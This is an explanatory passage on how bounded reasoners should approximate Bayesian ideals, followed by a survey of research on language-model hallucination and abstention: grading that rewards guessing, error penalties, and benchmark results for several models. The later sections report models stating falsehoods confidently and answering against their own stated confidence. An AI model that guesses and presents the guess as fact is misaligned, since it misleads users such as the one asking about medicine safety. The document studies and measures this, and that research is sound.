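This matters less when developers have more relevant data. If two developers with different priors have a million logged questions about common medicines and a record of what happened to the patients, they will usually agree on which program is better, just as the first two people with the coin agreed after 1,000 tosses. For two medicines that nobody has yet taken together, they may still choose different programs, and each choice will be the best under that developer's prior.

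## Whether a limited reasoner should imitate an ideal one

Two developers who agreed on a prior could still disagree about how a limited assistant should use it. An ideal reasoner would conditionalize on everything it had learned and keep all its credences coherent, but an assistant with ten seconds per question can't do either. The developers have to decide whether it should come as close to the ideal as it can or use methods that an ideal reasoner would never need.

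### One ranking, different limits

Carr (2022) argues in *Why Ideal Epistemology?* that ideal and non-ideal standards for belief have more in common than people think. What someone ought to do is the best thing possible in the circumstances, and speakers can hold more or fewer circumstances fixed. For example, Kerry ought to return her library books by 6:00. But it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, so she also ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true and both rely on the library's rules, but only the second takes it as given that she will be late.

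Carr thinks that "ought" works the same way for beliefs. A reasoner ought never to forget its evidence, but if it has forgotten some, its credences ought to fit what it remembers. Both standards rank options the same way, but the second excludes the option of not forgetting. This answers the complaint that an ideal nobody can meet is pointless, because the same ranking still applies to reasoners who fall short of the ideal.

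Her more controversial claim is that only the ideal standard is "normatively robust", meaning that it doesn't depend on convention or on an arbitrary choice of context. She argues that convention partly determines the ranking of everything below the ideal. One person might need to see 23 quokkas with black noses, and none without, before becoming 80% confident that all quokkas have them, while another might need only 19. Neither rule is clearly better at reaching the truth, but people can learn more from one another if they share a rule, so communities settle on one.

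Conventions can even rule out good reasoning. Carr describes a fictional Lagrange who leaps from the axioms of arithmetic to the theorem that every non-negative whole number is the sum of four squares. The inference is valid, yet most people would call it a lucky guess, because they can't check steps that large and have agreed to trust only smaller ones. An ideal reasoner could make the leap freely. Carr concludes that when ideal reasoning is out of reach, the best alternative isn't always the one most like it.

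The choice of which limits to excuse is also hard to justify. People usually excuse slow calculation and limited memory but not overconfidence or bias. Overconfidence is as widespread as the limits they excuse, so how common a limit is doesn't explain the difference. Whether people can improve doesn't explain it either, because they can improve their memory and logic with practice, just as they can work on their biases. Carr thinks any sharp line between the two kinds of limit could have been drawn elsewhere.

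Carr's argument for the ideal doesn't establish which prior an ideal reasoner should have. The quokka example doesn't depend on anyone's limits, since two ideal reasoners with different priors could also need different numbers of quokkas. Carr allows in a footnote that if only one set of standards is permissible, convention may single it out. Her claim is therefore most convincing for the logical part of the ideal, which includes coherence, and much weaker for the part that would determine whether 0.7 or 0.96 is the right credence in the safety of two medicines.

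### Two replies to Carr

In *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, Thorstad denies that a standard for limited reasoners has to depend on convention. For example, we could rank methods by how accurate they make a person's beliefs, without asking which rules other people follow.

Thorstad also proposes a principled way to choose which limits to hold fixed. Cognitive scientists distinguish a mind's fixed architecture, such as the capacity of its working memory, from the beliefs and processes that the architecture supports. If we hold only the architecture fixed, we excuse people for limited storage and speed, but not for delusional reasoning or an inflated opinion of their driving, because they could have reasoned better with the same architecture. Thorstad admits that this distinction isn't perfectly sharp. But neither is the distinction between culpable and innocent ignorance, which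 most philosophers still accept.

This is a good answer for people, who can't replace their architecture when they have a decision to make, but it is less helpful for software. An assistant has to work with the memory it has, but its developer could have given it more. Whether a small memory excuses a bad answer therefore depends on whether we are judging the assistant or the developer, which is an example of the dependence on context that Carr describes.

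The other reply, *Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026), is due to appear in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*. It argues that studying ideal reasoners isn't enough to establish robust norms without also confirming that the main results hold in other contexts. It also argues that capturing the fundamental nature of norms for belief requires the frameworks of non-ideal epistemology, the study of norms that ordinary people can usually meet.

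"Robust" seems to mean something different here, closer to what scientists mean when a result still holds after the assumptions change. Carr could therefore accept the first claim without giving up her own. But this sense gives developers a more useful test. If a result about ideal reasoners fails once the reasoner has a single flaw, it gives no reason to build an assistant that only partly resembles an ideal reasoner.

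### A guaranteed improvement

The accuracy argument compared incoherent credences only with fully coherent ones, which a limited reasoner may never reach. The philosophers Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel proved that partial progress helps too. Under a range of plausible measures, any step straight towards the nearest coherent credences reduces error in every possible case, as Thorstad (2021) explains in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*. De Bona and Staffel also showed that a reasoner can reduce its exposure to sure losses by becoming less incoherent.

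Suppose an assistant has a credence of 0.9 that two medicines are safe to take together and 0.3 that they are unsafe. The table gives the summed squared error for these credences and three possible repairs.

| Credences in "safe" and "unsafe" | Error if safe | Error if unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3, unchanged | 0.10 | 1.30 |
| 0.85 and 0.25, after subtracting 0.05 from each | 0.085 | 1.285 |
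| 0.8 and 0.2, after subtracting 0.1 from each | 0.08 | 1.28 |
| 0.75 and 0.25, after dividing each by their total | 0.125 | 1.125 |

The probabilities in the second row are still incoherent, but their error is lower than the first row's in both cases. The sure loss on a pair of tickets like those in the betting argument also falls from 0.20 to 0.10.

A programmer might well choose the last repair, since dividing by the total is the usual way to make numbers add up to 1. It produces coherent credences, but if the medicines are safe, the error rises from 0.10 to 0.125. De Bona and Staffel's result guarantees that some moves towards coherence improve accuracy, but this repair isn't one of them.

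### Better moves without a guarantee

The guaranteed move may not be the best one either. Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* describes Joshua, who knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads. His credence in heads is 0.2, as it should be, but his credence in tails is also 0.2. The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 for each. The next table compares several pairs of credences, using the known chance to calculate their expected error. The last column shows how much a bookmaker could be sure of winning from him per unit staked.

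| Credence in heads | Credence in tails | Expected error | Sure loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.545 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.04 | 0 |

Joshua should raise his credence in tails and leave his credence in heads unchanged. If he goes only halfway, to 0.2 in heads and 0.5 in tails, he is still incoherent, but his expected error is lower than if he held the coherent credences 0.5 and 0.5. The credences in the last row are also coherent, but they give a higher expected error than the credences he started with.

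His choices can also get worse as he becomes more coherent. Suppose one bet pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, while another loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. At the true chance, the first is worth 3.8 and the second 4.6. The second is better whenever the probability of heads is below one third. If Joshua goes by his credence in heads, he now chooses correctly. After moving to 0.35 and 0.35 he would choose the first bet, even though he has halved his sure loss. (Had he gone by his credence in tails, he would have chosen the first bet all along.)

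Konek concludes that exposure to sure losses is a poor measure of how well credences guide action. A conspiracy theorist and an excellent forecaster may both be coherent, and so equally safe from sure losses, but the forecaster will make better decisions. Konek suggests measuring the practical value of credences by the results of the choices they lead to, averaged over the decisions a person might face. This average behaves like a proper scoring rule, much as one would expect from Schervish's result.

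With that change, Konek can restore a version of the guarantee. For credences in a claim and its negation, some small change improves both accuracy and practical value whatever happens, as long as the scoring rules that measure accuracy and practical value are similar enough. The Brier and logarithmic scores meet this condition, but pairing the logarithmic score with the spherical score, another proper rule, does not. With that pair, no small change to credences of 0.9 and 0.2 is guaranteed to improve both. Konek doesn't have a full defence of the assumption that a reasoner's two rules will be similar.

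De Bona and Staffel's result is compatible with these points, because it allows Joshua to use what he knows about the coin. Konek notes that Staffel's theory is meant for evaluating credences, not as general advice on how to change them. Staffel suggests moving towards the nearest coherent credences only when the reasoner has no information that favors another direction. An assistant that has just looked up two medicines usually has such information.

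A reasoner with one flaw it can't fix may even do better by adding another. Daoust, in *The Comparison Problem for Approximating Epistemic Ideals*, imagines someone stuck with a credence of 0.6 in a claim whose chance is 0.5. Coherence requires a credence of 0.4 in the claim's negation, but a credence of 0.5 gives a slightly lower total expected error, 0.51 rather than 0.52. So obeying as many of the ideal's rules as possible isn't always the best policy. Staffel makes the same point herself.

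### The price of a more coherent method

So far we have compared credences without asking how a reasoner would get from one set to another. Thorstad (2021) argues that the methods that produce the most accurate beliefs or the best decisions often aren't the most coherent. His main example is buying a car with an automatic transmission.

| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
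| Safety rating | 4 stars | 2.5 stars | 1 star |

One simple method is to buy the cheapest car and consider safety only if prices are equal. A buyer who does this chooses consistently, but would reject a much safer car to save a dollar. A more sensible method is to ignore price differences under $1,000 and compare safety instead. Car A is safer than B and costs $400 more, so this buyer chooses A over B. B is safer than C and costs $800 more, so the buyer chooses B over C. But A costs $1,200 more than C, so the buyer chooses C over A.

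These preferences are circular. No fixed value per star fits both choices, because choosing B over C would mean that the buyer valued a star at more than about $533, while choosing C over A would mean that the buyer valued it at less than $400.

A defender of coherence can reply that the buyer should decide what a star is worth and add up the totals. With three cars and two features, this is easy and gives better results. A buyer who values a star at $600 should choose A, but if all three cars are on offer, the shortcut first rejects A as too expensive compared with C and then chooses B. Thorstad answers that limited reasoners often can't consider all the relevant information. The shortcut looks up safety ratings only when prices are close, which saves a lot of work if there are hundreds of cars and dozens of features. His example illustrates how a useful shortcut can produce incoherence,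 but it doesn't establish how often the tradeoff occurs.

A method that may make judgments of fact more accurate can also make them inconsistent. To judge which of two cities is larger, people can go through a list of clues, such as whether each city has an airport, and stop at the first clue that favors one of them. If they wait until one city is two clues ahead, a single misleading clue will do less harm. But they may then judge that A is larger than B, B larger than C, and C larger than A. Thorstad didn't test the accuracy of this method, but he expects it to be more accurate than stopping at the first clue, because counting all the clues often works about as well as more complicated statistics.

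Using several methods creates another kind of incoherence. Thorstad describes a shopper who carefully compares two cereals once, then buys the winner every week until it seems time to compare them again. By then the winner has been getting smaller and more expensive for months, so the shopper switches. The shopper's preference has reversed even though neither cereal has changed since the week before. Someone who never reconsidered would be more consistent but would keep buying the worse cereal. Similarly, an assistant that usually answers from memory and occasionally reviews the evidence may give two users different probabilities for the same pair of medicines. It could avoid this by never reviewing the evidence, but then it could keep giving an outdated answer.

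De Bona and Staffel's theorem is compatible with Thorstad's argument, because the theorem concerns credences and the argument concerns the methods that produce them. Even a repair that is certain to improve an assistant's credences may not be worth making if finding it takes up the ten seconds the assistant needed for the database. Subtracting 0.1 from each of two numbers takes almost no time, so an assistant that notices the problem has little excuse for not fixing it, but checking a million stored claims against one another may take too long to be worthwhile.

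Thorstad thinks that people who want limited reasoners to be as coherent as possible must either put coherence above everything else or explain how much accuracy they would give up for it. The accuracy argument suggests that they should give up none. If coherence is valuable because it makes credences more accurate, then a less coherent method that produces more accurate credences is better.

### Luck in what a reasoner learns

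Incoherent reasoners also have to learn from new evidence, and this can change how coherent they are. *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, by Babic, compares two people with credences about θ, the chance that a coin lands tails. The first person spreads credence over the possible values of θ in proportion to 1/(1 − θ), and the second in proportion to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)). A coherent reasoner's credences total 1. The first person's total is infinite and the second person's is π, so the second is closer to coherence.

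They toss the coin once and multiply their credence in each possible bias by the probability that bias gives to the result. If the coin lands tails, the totals are infinity and π/2, and the second person still counts as more rational. If it lands heads, the totals are 1 and π/2, and the first person does. The comparison now depends on the toss, although both people responded to it in the same way. Babic thinks that a comparison of rationality shouldn't depend on luck.

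Bayesians normally rescale their new credences to total 1 when they update, and the result depends on skipping this step. Without rescaling, even a coherent person who began with equal credence in every value of θ would have credences totaling only 0.5 after the toss. Babic skips the step on purpose, because rescaling would erase the incoherence he wants to compare. This is a fair way to ask how an incoherent reasoner should update, but it makes the example weak evidence against approximating coherence.

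The medicines example shows a similar effect without infinite totals. The assistant had credence 0.14 that the pair was safe and carried a warning, and 0.06 that it was unsafe and carried one, so its credence in a warning should have been 0.20. Suppose it is mistakenly 0.25, while its credence in no warning is correctly 0.80. If the assistant finds no warning, it divides by 0.80 and gets coherent credences of 0.95 for "safe" and 0.05 for "unsafe". If it finds a warning, it divides by 0.25 and gets 0.56 for "safe" and 0.24 for "unsafe", which add up to 0.80 instead of 1. An error of 0.05 has led to a shortfall of 0.20 because the database happened to contain a warning. This is a reason to be wary of applying an ideal rule to flawed credences, but also to repair small flaws early, since correcting 0.25 to 0.20 beforehand would have prevented the problem.

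### What an ideal counterpart can't know

We usually measure how far someone is from the ideal by imagining an ideal reasoner with the same evidence. Daoust argues that sometimes no such reasoner exists. In an experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, a philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. Most participants judged that she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This breaks the laws of probability, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

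Suppose a participant learns about the mistake and decides to rely more on experts when a question involves probability. That seems reasonable. But we can't assess the decision by asking what the participant's ideal counterpart would believe given the same knowledge, because the counterpart couldn't have the same knowledge. The participant knows "I am not ideally rational", which would be false for the counterpart, and nobody can know something false.

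If only half of the claims an assistant made with 70% confidence have come true, it should lower its confidence. Dawid's theorem implies that a coherent forecaster would remain certain of its long-run calibration, but the assistant has good reason not to copy that certainty, because it knows it isn't coherent.

One way out is to replace the ideal counterpart with an ideal adviser who knows about the assistant's flaws. Daoust notes that such an adviser might recommend quick rules of thumb over conditionalization, so this wouldn't explain why Bayesian ideals should matter to limited reasoners. Another way out is to compare reasoners only on requirements that don't depend on evidence, such as coherence, but this leaves out most of what a Bayesian wants from a reasoner. Daoust concludes that people can often, but not always, compare themselves with an ideal, so the value of the ideal can't rest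 entirely on approximating it.

### The Bayesian ideal and advanced AI

Some researchers use the Bayesian ideal to predict how very capable AI systems will reason, assuming that such systems will come to resemble it. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, criticized this way of thinking in a 2018 essay, *Realism about rationality*. He thought intelligence was more like the fitness of an organism than like momentum. Momentum has a short, exact definition and obeys simple laws, while fitness depends on countless details of an organism's body and surroundings, and no comparable formula captures it. Ngo doubted that evidence determines an objective credence even for reasoners with limited computing power. He also doubted that contradictory beliefs are very bad even when they do no harm.

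*Why I'm not a Bayesian* (2024) adds an objection to credences themselves. They apply to claims that are either true or false, but much of what people know consists of models that are only partly true. Newton's theory of gravity, for instance, is strictly false but good enough to plan a spacecraft's route. Assigning the theory a credence near zero would be correct but would give almost no guidance on when to use it.

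The best reply is an analogy between the Bayesian ideal and biological fitness. Biologists can't calculate a particular animal's fitness from first principles, but simple models of fitness still make good predictions. For example, when males are rare in a population, parents who produce more sons tend to have more grandchildren, which pushes the sex ratio back towards equality. The Bayesian ideal could be similarly useful. We can use it to identify errors that training is likely to reduce because they hurt the system's performance, even though we can't use it to predict what an advanced system will believe. Experiments by Damani and colleagues provide a little evidence for this, since rewarding calibration also reduced incoherence.

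Credences in models are a harder problem for the Bayesian. One answer is to assign credences instead to more specific claims, such as "Newton's theory will predict this spacecraft's position to within a kilometer", which will turn out true or false. This works for predictions that someone has thought of making, but it doesn't explain how a reasoner comes up with a new model.

The reply also supports a weaker prediction than some people who appeal to the ideal have wanted. Training removes an error only if the error lowers the reward and the system can learn to avoid it without giving up too much else. A trading program that offered bets like the reasoner who assigns 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain would soon lose money to its competitors, so its developers would have a strong reason to correct it. But an assistant that gives slightly inconsistent answers to two users who never meet might keep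 doing so however capable it became.

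## What happens when language models may decline to answer

Training may leave language models in the habit of guessing, because guessing usually doesn't lower the reward. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing when unsure can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this grading is one reason models still state falsehoods with confidence, an error researchers call hallucination. They revised the argument for *Nature* and added experiments in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.

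### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Abstention means declining to answer instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Under the usual grading, guessing was the model's best option. A model with no information about a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it, so a guess earns about 0.003 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. More generally, some possible answer must have a chance of being right, so abstaining is never the best response.

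Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its grading instructions, "I don't know" may score lower than a reply that contains factual errors.

Grading explains why guesses persist, but Kalai and colleagues trace the origin of wrong guesses to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. A country's capital appears there many times, but an ordinary person's birthday may appear only once, in an obituary, and the model can't work out a birthday it hasn't seen from any pattern. They prove that the share of arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that a model gets wrong after pretraining is at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in the text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model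 should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

This result applies to models whose probabilities for pieces of text are calibrated in a weak sense. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates may be well calibrated, but it has to pick one to produce a sentence, and it will nearly always pick a wrong one. It could avoid the falsehood by declining to answer or by saying how unsure it is.

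Better models will have fewer gaps in their knowledge, but Kalai and colleagues point out that some questions will remain unanswerable, such as those about unpublished birthdays. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, cites a related theorem by Bastounis and colleagues about systems that answer every rewording of a question consistently. If such a system never declines, it must give wrong answers infinitely often on some classes of problems, including one in basic arithmetic. Ravikumar doesn't claim that current models are consistent enough for the theorem to apply.

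### The price of a wrong answer

The remedy is an old one, which is to subtract points for wrong answers. Several national exams do this or used to, including the American SAT. Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L. A model with probability p of being right expects p − (1 − p)L from answering, which is above zero exactly when p exceeds L/(1 + L). To make answering pay only above a chosen threshold t, the examiner sets

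L = t/(1 − t)

A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 0.9 a penalty of 9. In the medicines example, compared with calling the pharmacist, the cautious user gained 5 by taking a safe pair and lost 105 by taking a harmful one. The loss was 21 times the gain, and a penalty of 21 corresponds to a threshold of 21/22, or about 0.95.

An examiner can create the same incentives without negative scores by giving 1 for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives the scores above.

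Suppose two systems are each asked 100 questions. System A gets 60 right and 40 wrong. System B gets 50 right, gets 10 wrong, and declines to answer 40.

| Threshold | Penalty per wrong answer | System A | System B | Declining every question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1/3 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −60 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −300 | −40 | 0 |

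A scores higher if errors carry no penalty, the two tie at a threshold of 0.25, and B scores higher at every threshold above that. Ranking the systems therefore requires specifying the penalty for a wrong answer.

The two systems tie at a threshold of 0.25. If both give the same answers to the 60 questions that B attempts, A gets 10 of the other 40 right, or 25%, so those extra guesses raise its score only if the threshold is below 0.25. At a threshold of 0.9, a system that declined every question would beat both. Answering then raises a system's score only if more than 90% of its answers are right, and B is right in 83%.

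A and B could also be the same model under different instructions. If it knew the penalty and its own chances of being right, it could guess freely like A when errors cost nothing, hold back like B at 0.5, and answer still fewer questions at 0.9. Kalai and colleagues call this "behavioral calibration". A tester can check for it by comparing right and wrong answers at several thresholds, without asking the model to state a probability. (Proper scoring rules average the same kind of penalty over all thresholds.)

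### Benchmarks that count abstentions

Some benchmarks already subtract points for errors. AA-Omniscience, which Jackson and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a fixed penalty of 1. According to Ravikumar, only three of the 36 models tested scored above zero, so the other 33 would have done at least as well by declining every question. A penalty of 1 suits users who lose as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one, but it is far too low for the cautious user of the two medicines.

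Ravikumar proposes that benchmarks report right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, along with measures of calibration. Readers could then apply their own penalty. Kalai and colleagues give such figures for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no scoring rule stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
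| GPT-5-mini, no scoring rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to make its best guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to make its best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

With no rule stated, o4-mini had higher accuracy, but GPT-5-mini scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.08. When the prompt told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini had slightly higher accuracy.

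GPT-5-mini seems to have chosen well when to abstain. Once it stopped declining, the share of questions it answered rose by 61.7 percentage points, but the share it got right rose by only 5.8. If its other answers stayed the same, about 9% of the extra guesses were right, compared with 43% of the answers it had chosen to give. But with no rule stated, it still gave more wrong answers than right ones, so it would have scored below zero at a penalty of 1 per wrong answer.

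### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues recommend "open-rubric" tests, in which each question includes the scoring rule for errors and abstentions. In February 2026, they ran SimpleQA in this form on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a simple check, in which the model answers twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table gives average scores without and with the check.

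| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Score, prompt states no penalty for errors | Score, prompt states a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, then 0.61 | 0.71, then 0.73 | 0.46, then 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, then 0.42 | 0.50, then 0.51 | 0.18, then 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, then 0.36 | 0.49, then 0.51 | 0.22, then 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, then 0.34 | 0.46, then 0.47 | 0.14, then 0.17 |

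When no rule was stated, the check reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. The check improved every score once the rule was stated. However, the comparison without a penalty used a different check, in which the model chose the better of its two answers, because abstaining is pointless when errors aren't penalized.

The check also raised all four models' scores when the researchers applied a penalty of 1 without announcing it. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for penalizing errors than for announcing the penalty. But even without the check, announcing the penalty of 1 in the prompt raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

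In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But they still answered too often. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a threshold. An assistant asked about two medicines has to judge for itself how serious an error would be, and open-rubric tests don't measure how well it does this.

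### Penalties of up to 100

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found a much weaker response to penalties. In their test, RiskEval, they told ten models that a right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost a stated number of points between 0.1 and 100. They also required the models to state their confidence. The questions came from the benchmarks GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from dozens of fields).

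At a penalty of 100, answering is worthwhile only above 99% confidence, yet abstention hardly increased as the penalty rose. It also changed very little when the researchers told the models to use their stated confidence in deciding whether to answer. The stated confidence stayed the same at every penalty, as it should, because the penalty for an error doesn't affect whether an answer is right.

Wang and colleagues then calculated what each model would have scored if a program had released its answers only when the model's stated confidence reached the threshold. The next table shows the results for five of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and more. The researchers divided each score by 1 plus the penalty to make scores comparable across penalties. On this scale, a model that declines every question scores 0, and one that answers every question wrongly scores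 close to −1.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Calibration error | Score by its own choices | Score if a program obeyed its confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 0.58 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 0.48 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.89 | 0.50 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 0.76 | 0.47 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next (thinking) | 0.94 | 0.82 | −0.790 | −0.369 |

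GPT-5-mini scored 0.537 less than it would have by declining every question. Its decisions accounted for 0.450 of this loss, which it would have avoided by following its own stated confidence. Its choices matched that confidence only 26% of the time. The remaining 0.087 came from miscalibration, because a model with calibrated confidence wouldn't expect to score worse by following it than by declining every question.

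Wang and colleagues conclude that models often "know" they might be wrong but fail to act on it. These figures are weak evidence that GPT-5-mini knew which of its answers were wrong, since its calibration error was very large (0.58). At penalties of 10 or more, the confidence threshold for answering is at least 0.91, so a model that stated 0.5 for every answer would decline every question and score 0, even though its stated confidence would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. GPT-5-nano, which stated the lowest confidence on average, scored closest to zero. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from answering fewer questions.

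The conclusion has better support on GPQA Diamond, where GPT-5-mini's calibration error was only 0.087. Averaged over all penalties, the model scored 0.252 when it chose whether to answer, and would have scored 0.320 if it had followed its stated confidence. Both scores are higher than it would have got by declining every question, so its stated probabilities were useful, but it didn't make full use of them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the confidence a model states may differ from whatever internal estimate guides its choices.

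The calculation is also relevant to bounded optimality, because a program can compare a number with a threshold in almost no time. All ten models would have scored higher on Humanity's Last Exam if they had used their stated confidence to decide whether to answer, so none of them was using the best method available to it on those questions.

### When the wording matters more than the penalty

Another way to encourage abstention is to reward it. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote a prompt that offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. They also asked the model for its confidence and listed five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is 2p − 1, so answering beats abstaining only when p is above 0.7.

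The researchers tested the I-CALM prompt on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure subjects. After each abstention, they made the model guess anyway to find out whether it had withheld a right or a wrong answer. The table gives the results for GPT-5 mini. The last column applies I-CALM's payoffs to the other two columns, although only the I-CALM prompt included those payoffs.

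| Method | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 97.0% | 53.3% | −0.05 |
| I-CALM prompt | 56.4% | 35.5% | 0.34 |
| Releasing the same number of answers, highest stated confidence first | 56.4% | 32.3% | 0.37 |
| Instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain | 29.0% | 22.0% | 0.45 |

The I-CALM prompt made GPT-5 mini much more cautious, but still not cautious enough for the prompt's own payoffs, under which declining every question would have scored 0.40. The plain instruction did best with GPT-5 mini, but it led Llama-3-8B to decline 99.8% of the questions.

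Zong and colleagues also measured how well each method withheld wrong answers while keeping right ones, by subtracting the share of right answers withheld from the share of wrong answers withheld. I-CALM scored 0.44 for GPT-5 mini, slightly below the 0.48 from ranking answers by stated confidence. But averaged over three models, I-CALM did 28.7% better than that ranking. Zong and colleagues found that the announced reward for abstaining was the most effective part of the prompt.

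*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) shows that more abstention doesn't prove a model is comparing its chance of being right with the threshold. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models, with three to eight billion parameters, using the wording of Kalai and colleagues. At a stated threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", abstention rose to 91%.

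Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should also have increased abstention. Instead, abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the extra line and by 5.5 points without it. A tester who saw only the 91% might have concluded that these models were being careful because the threshold was high, but they abstained just as much at a low one.

The larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the same wording, so capability may explain part of the difference. The weak response in RiskEval may also be partly due to its prompt, which stated only the penalty, so a model had to work out that a penalty of 10 means a threshold of 0.91.

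### Is the probability wrong, or the decision?

A model that answers too often may overestimate its chance of being right, or it may estimate that chance well but answer regardless. Moon used two tests to tell these causes apart.

A model's choices show a reversal if it declines a question at one threshold, such as 0.5, but answers it at a higher one, such as 0.9. No fixed probability of being right can justify both choices. Across five thresholds, Moon found reversals on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% in the worst case. These look like failures in deciding whether to answer, although Moon allows that stating a different threshold might have changed a model's confidence.

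In the other test, Moon showed each model one of its own answers, the probability that it was right, and the scoring rule. If the probability was 70%, for example, the model should have given the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and withheld it at 0.9. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. Bad probability estimates can't fully explain this score, because the prompt supplied the probability, although some models' decisions also depended on their own assessments of the answer.

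Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, were better at applying a threshold to a given number, scoring 0.46 and 0.31 on this test. But this ability didn't carry over to their own uncertainty. When they had to judge their own answers with the "I abstain" line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 percentage points.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for Qwen3-14B that help separate the two kinds of failure. The experiments used 2,000 questions from TriviaQA and 500 from NQ-Open, two sets of short factual questions, with thresholds (t) of 0.65 and 0.85. A right answer earned 1 − t, a wrong one lost t, and abstaining earned 0, which creates the same incentives as the penalty formula.

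| Who decides, and on what basis | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong among those answered | TriviaQA: score | NQ-Open: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| A program, using the model's raw probability | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.075 | −0.229 |
| A program, using a corrected probability | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | −0.031 |
| A program, using a trained judge's probability | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | −0.012 |

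The raw probability reflects how strongly the model favors "True" over "False" when asked whether its answer is right. The researchers corrected it using 500 TriviaQA answers whose correctness they knew. The trained judge is a copy of the model trained on 8,000 TriviaQA answers marked right or wrong, and they corrected its probabilities the same way.

When the model no longer decided whether to answer, its loss on TriviaQA fell by a little under half, though the comparison is rough because the prompt was also slightly different. Correcting the probabilities turned the loss into a small gain, so they seem to have been the larger problem for this model.

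The correction changed the probabilities but not how they ranked the answers, which limited how much it could help. At a threshold of 0.85, only two of the 2,000 TriviaQA answers passed. Given one right and one wrong answer, the trained judge scored the right one higher 85% of the time, compared with 78% for the original probability. At the same threshold, it released about 21% of the answers, and 11% of those were wrong.

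### Training the model to decide for itself

A separate judge takes extra computing for every answer, which could be avoided if the model itself learned when to abstain. RLCR and similar methods reward calibrated confidence but don't teach a model how to act on it. Terven and colleagues instead trained Qwen3-14B with reinforcement learning, using their own scores as the reward. They compared four versions of the training, and all the differences between them could have been due to chance. The best version scored +0.009 on TriviaQA, less than the program that used corrected probabilities.

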